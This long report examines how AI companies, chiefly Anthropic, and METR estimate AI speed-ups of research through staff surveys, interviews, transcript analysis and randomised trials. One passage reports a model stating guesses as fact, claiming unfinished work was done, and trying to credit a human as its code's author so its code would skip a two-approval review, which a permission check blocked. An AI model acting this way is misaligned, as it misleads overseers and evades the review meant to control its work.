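For Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied mainly on its daily experience of using the model, and the 18-person survey was now only supporting evidence. The Responsible Scaling Officer judged, from talking to employees and watching their work, that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic called this an informed judgement but acknowledged that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible".

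The company had also changed the threshold. A model would now cross it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The survey still asked about entry-level staff, so a participant could answer that Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level employee without implying that it had crossed the new threshold.

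Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reported no separate staff survey. For Opus 4.7 and 4.8, released between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, the company had relied on the fact that a more capable earlier model was still below the threshold. In its July 2026 *System Card*, Anthropic also judged Opus 5 to be no more capable overall than Fable 5. The September 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again reported no survey, and Anthropic didn't run the old automated tests either.

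Anthropic instead published evidence from use of the model, which can reveal things that nobody would think to mention in a survey. The company examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5. In 41 of them the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. In one case, Claude tried to list a person as the author of its code, because code written by an AI agent needed two approvals and human code needed only one. A permission check blocked the attempt.

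Anthropic also developed CoBench, a test based on real problems that its engineers had solved. The model being tested is given the company's code, logs and internal messages as they were at a past date and has to work out what went wrong. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. CoBench draws on staff expertise without asking staff for their opinions, although another AI model grades the answers.

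These are useful additions, but outsiders can no longer see how staff opinion is divided. They can question a result of eleven, three and two, as METR did, much more easily than a company's general statement that it has used a model extensively and doesn't find it close to replacing people.

Anthropic wrote in June that its internal measures of acceleration still included "direct productivity estimates", but that it was difficult to be fully transparent about these measures for competitive reasons. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, expected researchers' subjective productivity estimates to have low commercial sensitivity. A government could reasonably ask to see Anthropic's estimates in confidence.

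### Interviews about a sudden improvement

Anthropic also used staff interviews to examine whether earlier Claude models had sped up the progress that led to Mythos Preview. The company combines the results of many benchmarks into a single index of capability and tracks how fast it rises. In the period leading up to Mythos Preview, the index rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the analysts placed the start of that period. If earlier Claude models had caused this acceleration, AI might already have been speeding up its own development.

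Anthropic interviewed the researchers behind the advances it could identify, to confirm that AI had not significantly helped them make those advances. It called these interviews its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details of the advances were sensitive. An official with a security clearance could conduct the same interviews and perhaps learn those details.

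The interviewees may not have been neutral, though, because a researcher who says that Claude did much of the work gives up part of the credit for an important discovery. The interviewers were also looking for confirmation. An official would do better to ask for the chat logs and early drafts before asking who had the idea.

Later results make the researchers' account more plausible. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had been. If AI had started to speed up its own development, the gap should have grown with the next model. One human advance more easily explains a single jump.

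During the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some staff claimed that it made major research contributions by itself. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than, or different from, what staff first thought. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. A government interviewer who heard only the initial claims would have passed on a false alarm. However, Anthropic acknowledged that it followed up only on positive claims, so it might have missed cases where staff underestimated the model's contribution.

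### Criticism and Anthropic's answers

Most of the detailed criticism concerns the Opus 4.6 survey, which Anthropic relied on again in its February 2026 risk report. METR assessed that report with access to the questionnaire and other non-public material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but largely because of outside evidence, such as METR's own tests and the months of public use without credible reports of such automation. The review considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

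One of METR's main objections was to the answer options. The most sceptical was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was 1%. That difference matters a lot when the capability is dangerous. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told participants at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs on whether the model needed stricter safeguards. The table with the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could encourage employees to understate what the model could do. Employees also knew that their answers might create extra work for the company just before a release.

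METR had a similar concern about the five follow-up conversations. People may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer to a colleague than on a form. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic could have reduced the problem by also contacting some of the eleven people who answered "unlikely", since some of them might have become less sceptical on reflection.

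The review also corrected a published result. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but it told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly said that it didn't. METR's more accurate version was that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer the question. The report also omitted that the survey asked about "modest" improvements in scaffolding, which made the result sound slightly stronger. METR expected Anthropic to correct both points.

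METR's other objections would apply even to a perfectly worded survey. It doubted that people could accurately judge AI's effect on their work, let alone predict what a model they had barely used could do with better tools. It also considered the replacement question too narrow. Research could speed up enormously if AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people only set the direction, even if no model had fully replaced a researcher.

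Anthropic had conceded some of this in advance, writing in the Opus 4.6 card that its case for ruling out the threshold was "more tenuous than for any previous model" and that such assessments would become much more ambiguous. It still defended the approach, arguing that measuring AI's real effects inside the company could be cheaper and more accurate than building a fixed set of tasks. It seems right about fixed tasks, which soon became too easy for the models, but its argument doesn't address the complaints about wording and follow-ups.

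For Mythos Preview, Anthropic published participants' answers about replacement without follow-up conversations, about two weeks after METR had shared a draft list of its disagreements. Five of 18 participants thought that replacement was already possible or had an even chance of becoming so within three months, a share similar to the five of 16 who had first given a positive answer about Opus 4.6. Anthropic suspected that a clarifying dialogue would lower the numbers, as it had for Opus 4.6. Readers could at least see the original answers and decide whether to discount them.

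In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reacted to the use of a staff survey for such a decision with "Yikes". He still thought Anthropic was right to release the model, but he was concerned that the process was breaking down and could not be relied on for a more capable future model. He also thought that every other company's system was worse.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes a separate criticism of the 4x productivity figure for Mythos Preview, which is that it is unclear what Anthropic meant. On one straightforward reading, the company would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI but could do four hours of work in every hour. The piece says that a real gain of this kind would be a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner. METR recommends asking about the value of the work instead of its speed, and surveying managers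 as well.

Anthropic had argued in the card that higher productivity on individual tasks does not speed up research by the same amount, partly because researchers need computing power to test promising ideas at scale. It estimated that 4x productivity made overall progress less than twice as fast, and that doubling the pace would take about 40x productivity.

Those two numbers imply a rough estimate of the actual effect. If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' productivity, and 40x productivity gives 2x progress, then the power is ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19. Productivity of 4x would therefore speed up progress by a factor of 4^0.19, or about 1.3. So the same poll could support a headline about staff being four times as productive or one about research going 30% faster. The 30% figure depends on Anthropic's estimate of how much researchers' productivity speeds up progress, which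 a government would need to examine as closely as the poll.

The 4x estimate itself may be too high. In an assessment that Anthropic included in its September card, METR suspected that staff had overestimated their gains.

### Broader surveys and a measure without staff

Anthropic has also surveyed its staff outside the release process. In 2025, Huang and colleagues surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed some employees. According to *Anthropic Publishes Internal Research* (2025), respondents used Claude in about 60% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and their estimated productivity gain had risen from 20% to 50%. The 50% gain is half the median that the 18 participants reported for Opus 4.5 at about the same time. Those participants were mostly heavy users judging a newer model, so both estimates could be accurate.

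Respondents also said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it. This makes the productivity figures harder to interpret, because some of the extra work may have been important and some may have been too minor to be worth doing before. Some employees worried that they were losing skills. An official might take this worry more seriously than the percentages, because a loss of skills would weaken human oversight of the models.

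*The AI expectations gap*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, reported that 91% of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly in what they expected of the future. Staff may be better informed, or an AI company may attract optimists. Either way, an official could not use a forecast for 2030 to learn what had changed inside the company that month.

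In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It based the estimate on ratings by its own models rather than on staff opinion. Models can rate far more work than a survey could cover, and using them avoids the problem of staff who tire of answering or worry about what a manager will think.

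Ratings made by a model may share the faults that Anthropic found in its models' other work. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5.1 card that the model often stated guesses as facts and exaggerated how complete its work was. A rating model with the same faults might give Claude too much credit. The result also depends on what "leading" a piece of work means. If a person chose the topic and Claude then chose the next ten experiments, the rater could credit either of them.

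A short staff survey could help check the estimate. Anthropic or a government could pick a random sample of the rated projects and ask the people involved who chose the goal, who planned the experiments and who noticed mistakes. Projects where their answers differed from the ratings would be good subjects for interviews.

### Other companies

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta appear not to have published comparable staff surveys. Anthropic ran all the AI company surveys in METR's list of earlier surveys on how AI affects the productivity of researchers and engineers. The other companies may well ask their staff similar questions privately.

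OpenAI could easily survey its own staff, because its researchers could say from experience whether a model had reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Without their answers, officials can't tell whether staff at different companies are noticing the same changes, and they end up scrutinising Anthropic most closely because it has published the most.

NVIDIA, which designs most of the chips used to train AI and also develops its own models, describes interviews with engineering teams in its safety framework as a source of early warning about risks. This is closer to Wasil's proposal than anything in Anthropic's cards, because an engineer can raise a problem that no existing survey question or test covers. But the framework only describes a procedure. To learn whether the interviews work, an official would have to ask NVIDIA when it last held them, what the engineers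 reported and what the company did about it.

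## How an outside survey separated speed from value

Anthropic's 4x figure for Mythos Preview did not distinguish between staff working faster and staff producing more value. METR ran its own survey between February and April 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. It kept the answers of 349 technical workers, more than a third of whom were academics or PhD students.

### One week, two answers

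Both kinds of uplift are ratios:

- speed uplift = hours the tasks would have taken without AI ÷ hours they took with AI
- value uplift = value of the work done with AI ÷ value the same person would have produced without AI in the same hours

A researcher with a 40-hour week might spend 25 hours on core tasks that would have taken her 50 hours without AI. While she waits for her experiments to run, she spends the other 15 hours on side tasks, such as an interactive dashboard for her data. The side tasks would have taken her 90 hours without AI, but each of those 90 hours is worth only a tenth as much as an hour of core work.

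| | Hours with AI | Hours without AI | Value, in hours of core work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core tasks | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Side tasks | 15 | 90 | 9 |
| Total | 40 | 140 | 59 |

Her speed uplift is 140/40, or 3.5x. Without AI she would have spent all 40 hours on core tasks, because at half the speed she would never have caught up with her experiments. Her value uplift is therefore 59/40, or about 1.5x. The company had gained the equivalent of about one extra researcher for every two it employed, but an official who heard "3.5x" might think it had more than tripled its research staff.

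The speed figure also depends on which tasks she has in mind. METR (2026) distinguishes old tasks, which a person would do in a typical day without AI, from new tasks, which the same person chooses once AI is available. Under some simplifying assumptions, the uplift in value falls between the uplift on old tasks and the uplift on new ones.

METR's example is an engineer who divides the day equally between writing documents and writing pull requests (proposed changes to code). AI speeds up only the pull requests. If the value of the day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, the three measures come out as follows:

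| Measure | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 1.33x | 1.67x |
| Uplift in value | 1.41x | 2.24x |
| Uplift on new tasks | 1.5x | 3x |

The measures spread out as the tool improves, so the choice of question matters more with each new model.

The researcher waiting for her experiments is an exception to this ranking, because her uplift on old tasks is 2x, which is higher than her value uplift. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove the ranking for someone whose only limited resource is time, who divides it optimally, and who gets twice the value from doing twice as much of everything. The researcher is also short of computing power. If she could run as many experiments as she liked, she would spend all 40 hours on core tasks and her value uplift would be 2x. At a company where staff have to wait for chips,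 answers to even a cautious question about time saved on old tasks could overstate the value gained.

The gain in speed can exceed the gain in value by any amount. METR calls work that people take on only because AI has made it easier "Cadillac tasks". Either Cunningham or Whitfill began building personal apps with Claude Code once Opus 4.5 could produce a working one at the first attempt. Earlier tools had reduced the effort, but not enough for him to bother, which suggests that the apps were never worth much to him. Saving months of work on such an app would make his speed uplift enormous.

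Similar caution applies to time savings estimated by someone else. In an analysis of Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own technical staff, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time needed by a factor of about 1.5 to 13 on the tasks where they used it. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit and puts the true productivity gain substantially lower.

### Whom METR asked, and how

The 349 respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average they had programmed for 12 years, used AI for programming for 19 months, and used AI agents for seven months. Half regularly used Claude Code, and about half lived in the US.

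METR found most respondents through GitHub, academic directories, the social network X, its own staff and their professional contacts. It paid about 70% of them an average of $200 each. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, though the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. People with strong views on AI, or a lot of practice with it, may have been more likely to take part. The results therefore can't be generalized to all technical workers, let alone to staff at frontier AI companies. METR wants to repeat the survey inside those companies.

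One question asked about speed. Three asked about value, which METR defined as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable":

- How many months would it have taken to deliver equally valuable work to last month's without AI?
- How many copies of the respondent, with the same skills but no AI, would the team need to hire as a replacement?
- What fraction of the value would the respondent have produced without AI?

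For one of the value questions, METR also asked people to look back to March 2025 and ahead to March 2027.

| Estimate | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Speed uplift, around March 2026 | 3x |
| Value uplift, around March 2026, across the three questions | 1.4x to 2x |
| Value uplift in March 2025, looking back | 1.3x |
| Value uplift in March 2026, same wording | 2x |
| Value uplift in March 2027, forecast | 2.5x |

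VibecodedThis' blog post *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers* gives a higher value uplift (1.6x to 2.1x) and forecast (2.9x) than METR's own page, which now gives 1.4x to 2x and 2.5x. The higher figures probably come from an earlier version of the results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also cites the lower range.

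Respondents gave higher estimates for speed than for value, as METR had predicted, although METR was surprised that the gap wasn't larger. A small part of someone's work can inflate their speed estimate. If AI doesn't help with 90% of their week, but in the other 10% they make a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, their speed uplift is 0.9 + 30 × 0.1, or 3.9x. Respondents may have left such projects out, or they may not have done this calculation.

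### Consistent answers can still be wrong

The three value questions partly served as checks on one another. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that they would have produced half the value without it. Many answers didn't match, and the medians differed noticeably. METR had also expected higher numbers from the "copies" question than from the "months" question, because two people rarely get twice as much done as one, but it found no clear sign of this. The answers were moderately correlated, so respondents seem to have had a general sense of how useful AI was but no precise idea of what each question meant.

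METR also gave each response points for signs of carelessness. It gave three points for claiming more experience with AI agents than with language models of any kind, and three for speed and value answers that pointed in opposite directions. METR removed the 10 of the original 359 respondents who had more than five points. Only about a third of respondents had no points, and the most common problem was an impossible division of working time. Stricter or looser filtering would have changed few of the main results, but the 3x speed figure was among the more sensitive to it.

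These checks can catch careless answers, but they would miss a person who overestimates everything by half. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points on average. The survey's median of 1.3x for March 2025 is close to what those developers believed at the time, so respondents may have remembered an impression that was already wrong.

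METR also asked what respondents would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of that month's salary. This seems broadly compatible with a large benefit, but METR considers it weak evidence. Some people offered more than METR's estimate of their entire wage, which it had made using Claude. An employee also has little reason to pay for a tool when the employer gets most of the value.

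METR's own staff reported the lowest value uplift of any group. They may have known about the earlier experiment and lowered their estimates, making them more accurate. They may also have corrected too far, had different work, or had fewer chances to switch to tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If it is right, telling respondents about past overestimates before they answer might make a survey more accurate, though it might also just prompt them to give lower numbers.

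At the other extreme, seven people gave answers of at least 10x to two or more of the value questions, and METR looked at each in detail:

- Two had produced public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain.
- Two described achievements that seemed beyond what AI agents could do.
- One probably did have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value.
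- Two had given too little information to judge.

METR could not confirm a tenfold gain in value in any of the seven cases. An official who hears such a claim in an interview could ask to see the work.

### From faster staff to faster progress

Even an accurate value uplift describes one person's work, and a company's research also depends on computing power. As an illustration, suppose the rate of progress depends equally on labour and computing power and varies with the square root of each:

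progress = √labour × √computing power

If AI doubles every researcher's effective labour and the company gets no extra chips, progress speeds up by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. For progress to go twice as fast, AI would have to quadruple their effective labour.

The square root is only a convenient assumption. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research prefers an exponent of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power, and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible. The choice makes a large difference:

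| Exponent on labour | Effect of a 2x staff uplift on research progress | Staff uplift needed to double research progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2x | 10x |
| 0.5 | 1.4x | 4x |
| 0.55 | 1.5x | 3.5x |
| 0.7 | 1.6x | 2.7x |

Greenblatt attributes about a third of AI progress to training larger models rather than to better research, which raises the staff uplift needed to double overall progress to about 5.3x. He puts the corresponding figure in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model at around 8x, far below Anthropic's 40x. The disagreement may come partly from different meanings of "uplift". Greenblatt uses it to mean making employees faster, which is worth more than increasing their number by the same multiple. He guessed that the actual uplift at Anthropic with Mythos Preview was about 1.55x.

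A fixed exponent might not describe research at all. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used two models of AI research and got opposite results. In the first, labour and computing power were strong substitutes, so a company with many AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. In the second, which accounted for the growing demands of frontier-scale experiments, they were strong complements, so extra labour would achieve little without more chips. The data on computing power and wages were limited, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

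They suggest that an easy way to learn more is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, and twice both. Under the square-root illustration, the answers would be 1.4x, 1.4x and 2x. If a manager instead answered 1.2x for twice the researchers, that would imply an exponent of about 0.26. Managers could be wrong too, but companies already make this kind of judgement when they divide a budget between salaries and chips.

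Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues dispute some of his assumptions, started from a count of code instead of a survey. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else, then under a standard economic model, 8x the code implies √8, or about 2.8x, the research output per person. With Greenblatt's exponents, that makes the company's research about 1.8 times as fast. The 2.8x figure could be too high, since AI may write longer code for the same result and researchers may write code they don't need. Kwa considered about 2.5x per person a reasonable central estimate.

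He did not find the lower company-wide figure reassuring, because computing power was tripling every year. At an exponent of 0.45, that growth alone multiplies research input by about 1.6 each year. A government that tracked only the staff uplift would miss this part of the acceleration.

An interviewer could avoid the conversion by asking staff about the whole company's progress. The *AI 2027* forecasters, who published a scenario of very rapid AI development in 2025, put this question to four frontier researchers in late 2024. The researchers estimated that AI made research at their companies about 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast. That estimate is now mainly of historical interest because the poll predates most use of coding agents. The poll also exposed a problem with the method. Based on the respondents' other answers, one of the forecasters thought that at least two had confused the effect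 on their own labour with the effect on overall progress.

These conversions matter because staff estimates already feed into forecasts of an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues calculate what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They find that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They use the uplift that engineers report to make a rough estimate of the actual gain per point, which is about 9% since coding agents appeared, and they see evidence that it is rising. If engineers overstate their gains, progress is further from the threshold than this estimate suggests.

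### Asking better questions

METR advises AI companies to ask about value and to survey managers or productivity researchers, who may be better able than individual employees to judge what the AI tools add. It also recommends using a large enough sample, and has criticised Anthropic's survey of 16 people as too small.

Greenblatt cares less about a representative sample than about hearing from employees who have thought hard about the different meanings of uplift. Ideally, he would have an outside party run the surveys and interviews the same way at every company. A government could give every employee a short questionnaire and hold longer interviews with those who understand the definitions best.

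METR also wants to survey the same people again, so that a change in the median could not come from a change in who answered. In March 2027, it could compare their forecast of 2.5x with what they then report. It would shorten the questionnaire, because many participants found it tiring. Another idea is to actually take AI tools away from some randomly chosen respondents for a month, after asking what they would accept in return. That might be hard to arrange, since many developers no longer want to do even half their work without AI.

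Officials could also ask about particular tasks and leave out the multiplier. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a list for this purpose. O\*NET is a US database that breaks about 1,000 jobs into tasks, but its descriptions are too broad to be useful here. One task it gives for computer research scientists is analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software. Epoch lists more than sixty research tasks in six categories, down to details such as catching problems in a training run while it is still going. It rates each task on a scale of automation:

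| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Occasionally helps with looking things up or polishing text |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

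Epoch based its ratings on its own subjective judgement, but it suggests using its list of tasks to survey researchers about their uplift on each one. An official could also ask engineers to rate the tasks on Epoch's scale, which wouldn't require them to imagine a month without AI. If engineers who monitor training runs changed their rating from 3 to 4 between two visits, the official would know which part of the work had changed and could ask who now decides to stop a failing run.

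The ratings would not show how much faster research was going. A task that takes ten minutes a week counts as much as one that takes two days, and a company could score 5 on nearly every task while the remaining few still slowed all of its research. Epoch also expects the list to need revision, because AI systems may have no use for some human tasks, such as writing memos for colleagues, and may do research in ways that look nothing like today's. Officials would need to end each questionnaire by asking what work is now done that isn't on the list.

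## Self-reports checked against experiments

METR could check its survey answers only against one another. To learn whether they were true, it would have had to measure how long people took on similar work with and without AI. METR had already done this in early 2025, in a randomised controlled trial that assigned tasks to each condition at random. The participants believed AI had made them faster, but it had slowed them down.

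### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. On average they had worked on their projects for five years. The projects were large, with more than a million lines of code on average, and had strict standards for accepting changes. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, and the trial went as follows:

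1. Each developer listed real tasks that their project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. Most took a few hours at most.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip allowed or forbade AI for that task.
4. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, submitted it for review and reported how long it had taken.
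5. At the end of the study, the developer estimated how much AI had changed the time needed.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR also asked outside experts to predict the result.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on time needed |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | 39% less |
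| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | 38% less |
| The developers, before each task | 24% less |
| The developers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The developers therefore overestimated the time they had saved by 39 percentage points, which METR usually rounds to 40. The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study had so few participants, and METR's confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time. Even if the true figure was 2%, the developers were wrong by 22 points, despite having just spent many hours using the tools.

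The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with how long the tasks took (0.64 with AI allowed and 0.59 without). Becker and colleagues also relied on the developers' own records of hours worked to measure the slowdown. So the developers could report reasonably well how long a job had taken, but they went wrong when they had to compare that with how long it would have taken under the other condition, which they never saw. Answering questions about uplift requires this comparison.

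The screen recordings partly show where the time went. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them, and were idle slightly more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken easier work for faster work, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether they were accepting slower work because it was easier.

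The slowdown itself is now mostly of historical interest. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five:

- developers were too optimistic about AI
- they already knew their projects very well
- the projects were large and complex
- the AI was unreliable
- the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked

Someone starting a small new project in an unfamiliar programming language would have faced few of these problems, and Becker and colleagues warned readers not to conclude that AI slows developers down in every setting. One developer, who works on the LessWrong forum's code and took part in the study in February, wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that the models had already become much more capable since then.

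### A warning about surveys, and a softer view

Becker and colleagues concluded that the result showed the importance of running field experiments rather than "relying solely on expert forecasts or developer surveys". The same reasoning applies to AI companies. If a company had asked these 16 people how AI was affecting their work, they would have reported a sizeable gain, and their answers would have looked convincing because nearly everybody else expected a gain too.

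By May 2026, METR (2026) was calling surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence and urging AI companies to run better ones. The earlier warning was against relying on surveys alone, so this isn't quite a reversal. Surveys are cheap and easy to run inside a company, and they can cover matters that an experiment can't. But METR still considered it a severe problem that people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities.

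METR also noted that published surveys had tended to show larger gains than field experiments or similar studies. Part of that gap could reflect real progress in AI tools, so it doesn't show how much surveys exaggerate. Apart from METR's own trials, most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys came later, when the tools were much better.

A new experiment every few months would solve this problem. METR tried to run one, but developers were no longer willing to do what the design required.

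### Why the second trial failed

In August 2025, METR began a follow-up with 57 developers, 10 from the original trial and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, and METR again randomized whether they could use AI. This time METR paid them $50 an hour.

The raw results pointed towards a speed-up. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. But in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained that the data had a more basic flaw, because the developers who stood to gain most from AI were avoiding the experiment.

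More developers than before said they would not want to do half of their work without AI, even for pay and on tasks they chose themselves. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would have taken 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer leaves the tenth task out of the experiment, the experiment shows no saving.

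Other problems affected the result in different ways:

| Problem | Likely effect on the measured speed-up |
|---|---|
| Developers who expected the most from AI declined to take part | Too low |
| Developers held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI | Too low |
| Pay fell from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less by refusing | Too low, because it made the first two problems worse |
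| Some developers did not finish tasks once chance had ruled out AI | Probably too low, if they gave up on the slowest tasks |
| Developers did other work while AI agents were running, which made it hard to say how long each task took | Too low if they counted the waiting time, too high if they left out time spent supervising |
| The same task produced code, tests or documentation of different quality | Either direction |
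| Developers chose different kinds of tasks to suit AI | Could overstate the gain in value |

METR says the first three problems probably lowered the result. The directions given for the other problems' effects follow from how the trial measured time. METR judged the later problems less serious and thought its estimates were probably lower bounds, although the data were "only very weak evidence" for the size of any improvement since early 2025. It also noted that only a minority of developers and tasks seemed to be missing, which limits the error. However, the missing developers are probably the heaviest users of AI, and technical staff at frontier AI companies are more like them than like those who stayed.

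An outside analysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports the concern about held-back tasks. It estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. Developers may therefore have some idea of where AI helps, even if they misjudge how much. That would make an engineer's answer to "which tasks has the new model changed most?" more trustworthy than her answer to "how many times faster are you?", though the difference between 6% and 12% is too small to prove it.

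Based on conversations with participants, METR thought developers in early 2026 were probably getting a larger speed-up from AI than a year before. The experiment could no longer answer the question, so METR used the kind of evidence that its first trial had cast doubt on. This was reasonable, since developers who turn down $50 an hour to avoid working without AI are acting on a preference as well as stating one. But that preference doesn't prove that AI saves time, since the developers in the first trial would also have had reason to prefer AI if it made their work less tiring.

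### Estimating the time without AI from transcripts

METR's Amy Deng tested a method that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. Deng used 5,305 transcripts of seven METR staff using Claude Code in January 2026. For each session, one AI model summarised what Claude had done, and a second, the judge, estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI. The judge was supposed to ignore failed work and time spent setting up agents.

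Deng measured how long people spent by counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message. Someone who spent 20 minutes reading Claude's code without typing would seem to have spent no time on it. The time savings factor is the judge's estimate divided by the time people spent, and METR's range for it is 1.5x to 13x.

This range is only an upper limit, partly because people use AI for tasks they would not have done without it. Deng examined eight pieces of one person's finished work in detail. The equivalent of three and a half of them would not have existed without AI, and they accounted for about 47% of the estimated time that this person's tasks would have taken without it. People also don't spend all day with Claude Code. Someone who codes with it for four hours at a 4x speedup and spends another four hours in meetings would have needed 20 hours without AI, so the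 gain over the whole day is only 2.5x.

Deng also asked several of the staff to estimate, for a few days, how many times faster Claude Code had made the tasks they used it for. All their answers were lower than the transcript-based estimate, and most were below its 90% confidence interval. At first sight, this is the opposite of the 2025 result, in which developers' estimates were higher than the measured effect.

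These results do not show that staff now underestimate AI, however. The transcript figure is too high by design, and in most of the 34 cases Deng used to check the judge, its estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI were higher than people's. Because those checks relied on human estimates, the method is partly calibrated on the kind of judgement it would have to test. METR's staff may also have been unusually cautious, as they perhaps were in METR's survey. Deng suggests comparing the method with a randomised trial as a next step.

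The person with the highest factor averaged more than two main agents running at once, while the others mostly ran one at a time. Deng concluded that trials of people doing tasks one by one may understate what AI can do for someone who runs several agents at once. Staff at AI companies may increasingly work this way, which would also make it harder for them to estimate how long a single task took.

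Epoch AI has similarly used AI judges to estimate the human effort behind engineers' output. It describes the results as suggestive but not causal evidence, because nobody knows what the engineers would have built without AI. Both methods could still help officials check an interview. If an engineer reported a tenfold gain and even the generous estimate from her transcripts was threefold, the official could reasonably ask what she meant.

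### Two models, one task

In November 2026, METR piloted an experiment that avoids the main cause of the failure in 2025. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had AI and was randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active working time to speed up a model fine-tuning script as much as possible.

People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people using Opus 4.6 reached after eight hours, which METR describes as a speed-up of about 1.8x. This is a large difference for models whose system cards Anthropic released about four months apart.

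The design fixes several earlier problems. People have less reason to refuse because nobody has to work without AI. They can't hold back their favourite tasks, since METR sets the task. The speed of the script provides an objective score. Counting active human time avoids having to decide how to treat the minutes when an agent works alone.

But the pilot measures the gain from one model over another, not from AI over no AI. To estimate the total effect of AI on a company's research, an official would have to combine many such comparisons, and any error would carry over from one to the next. This matters less for regular interviews, because the official mainly wants to know what has changed since the previous visit.

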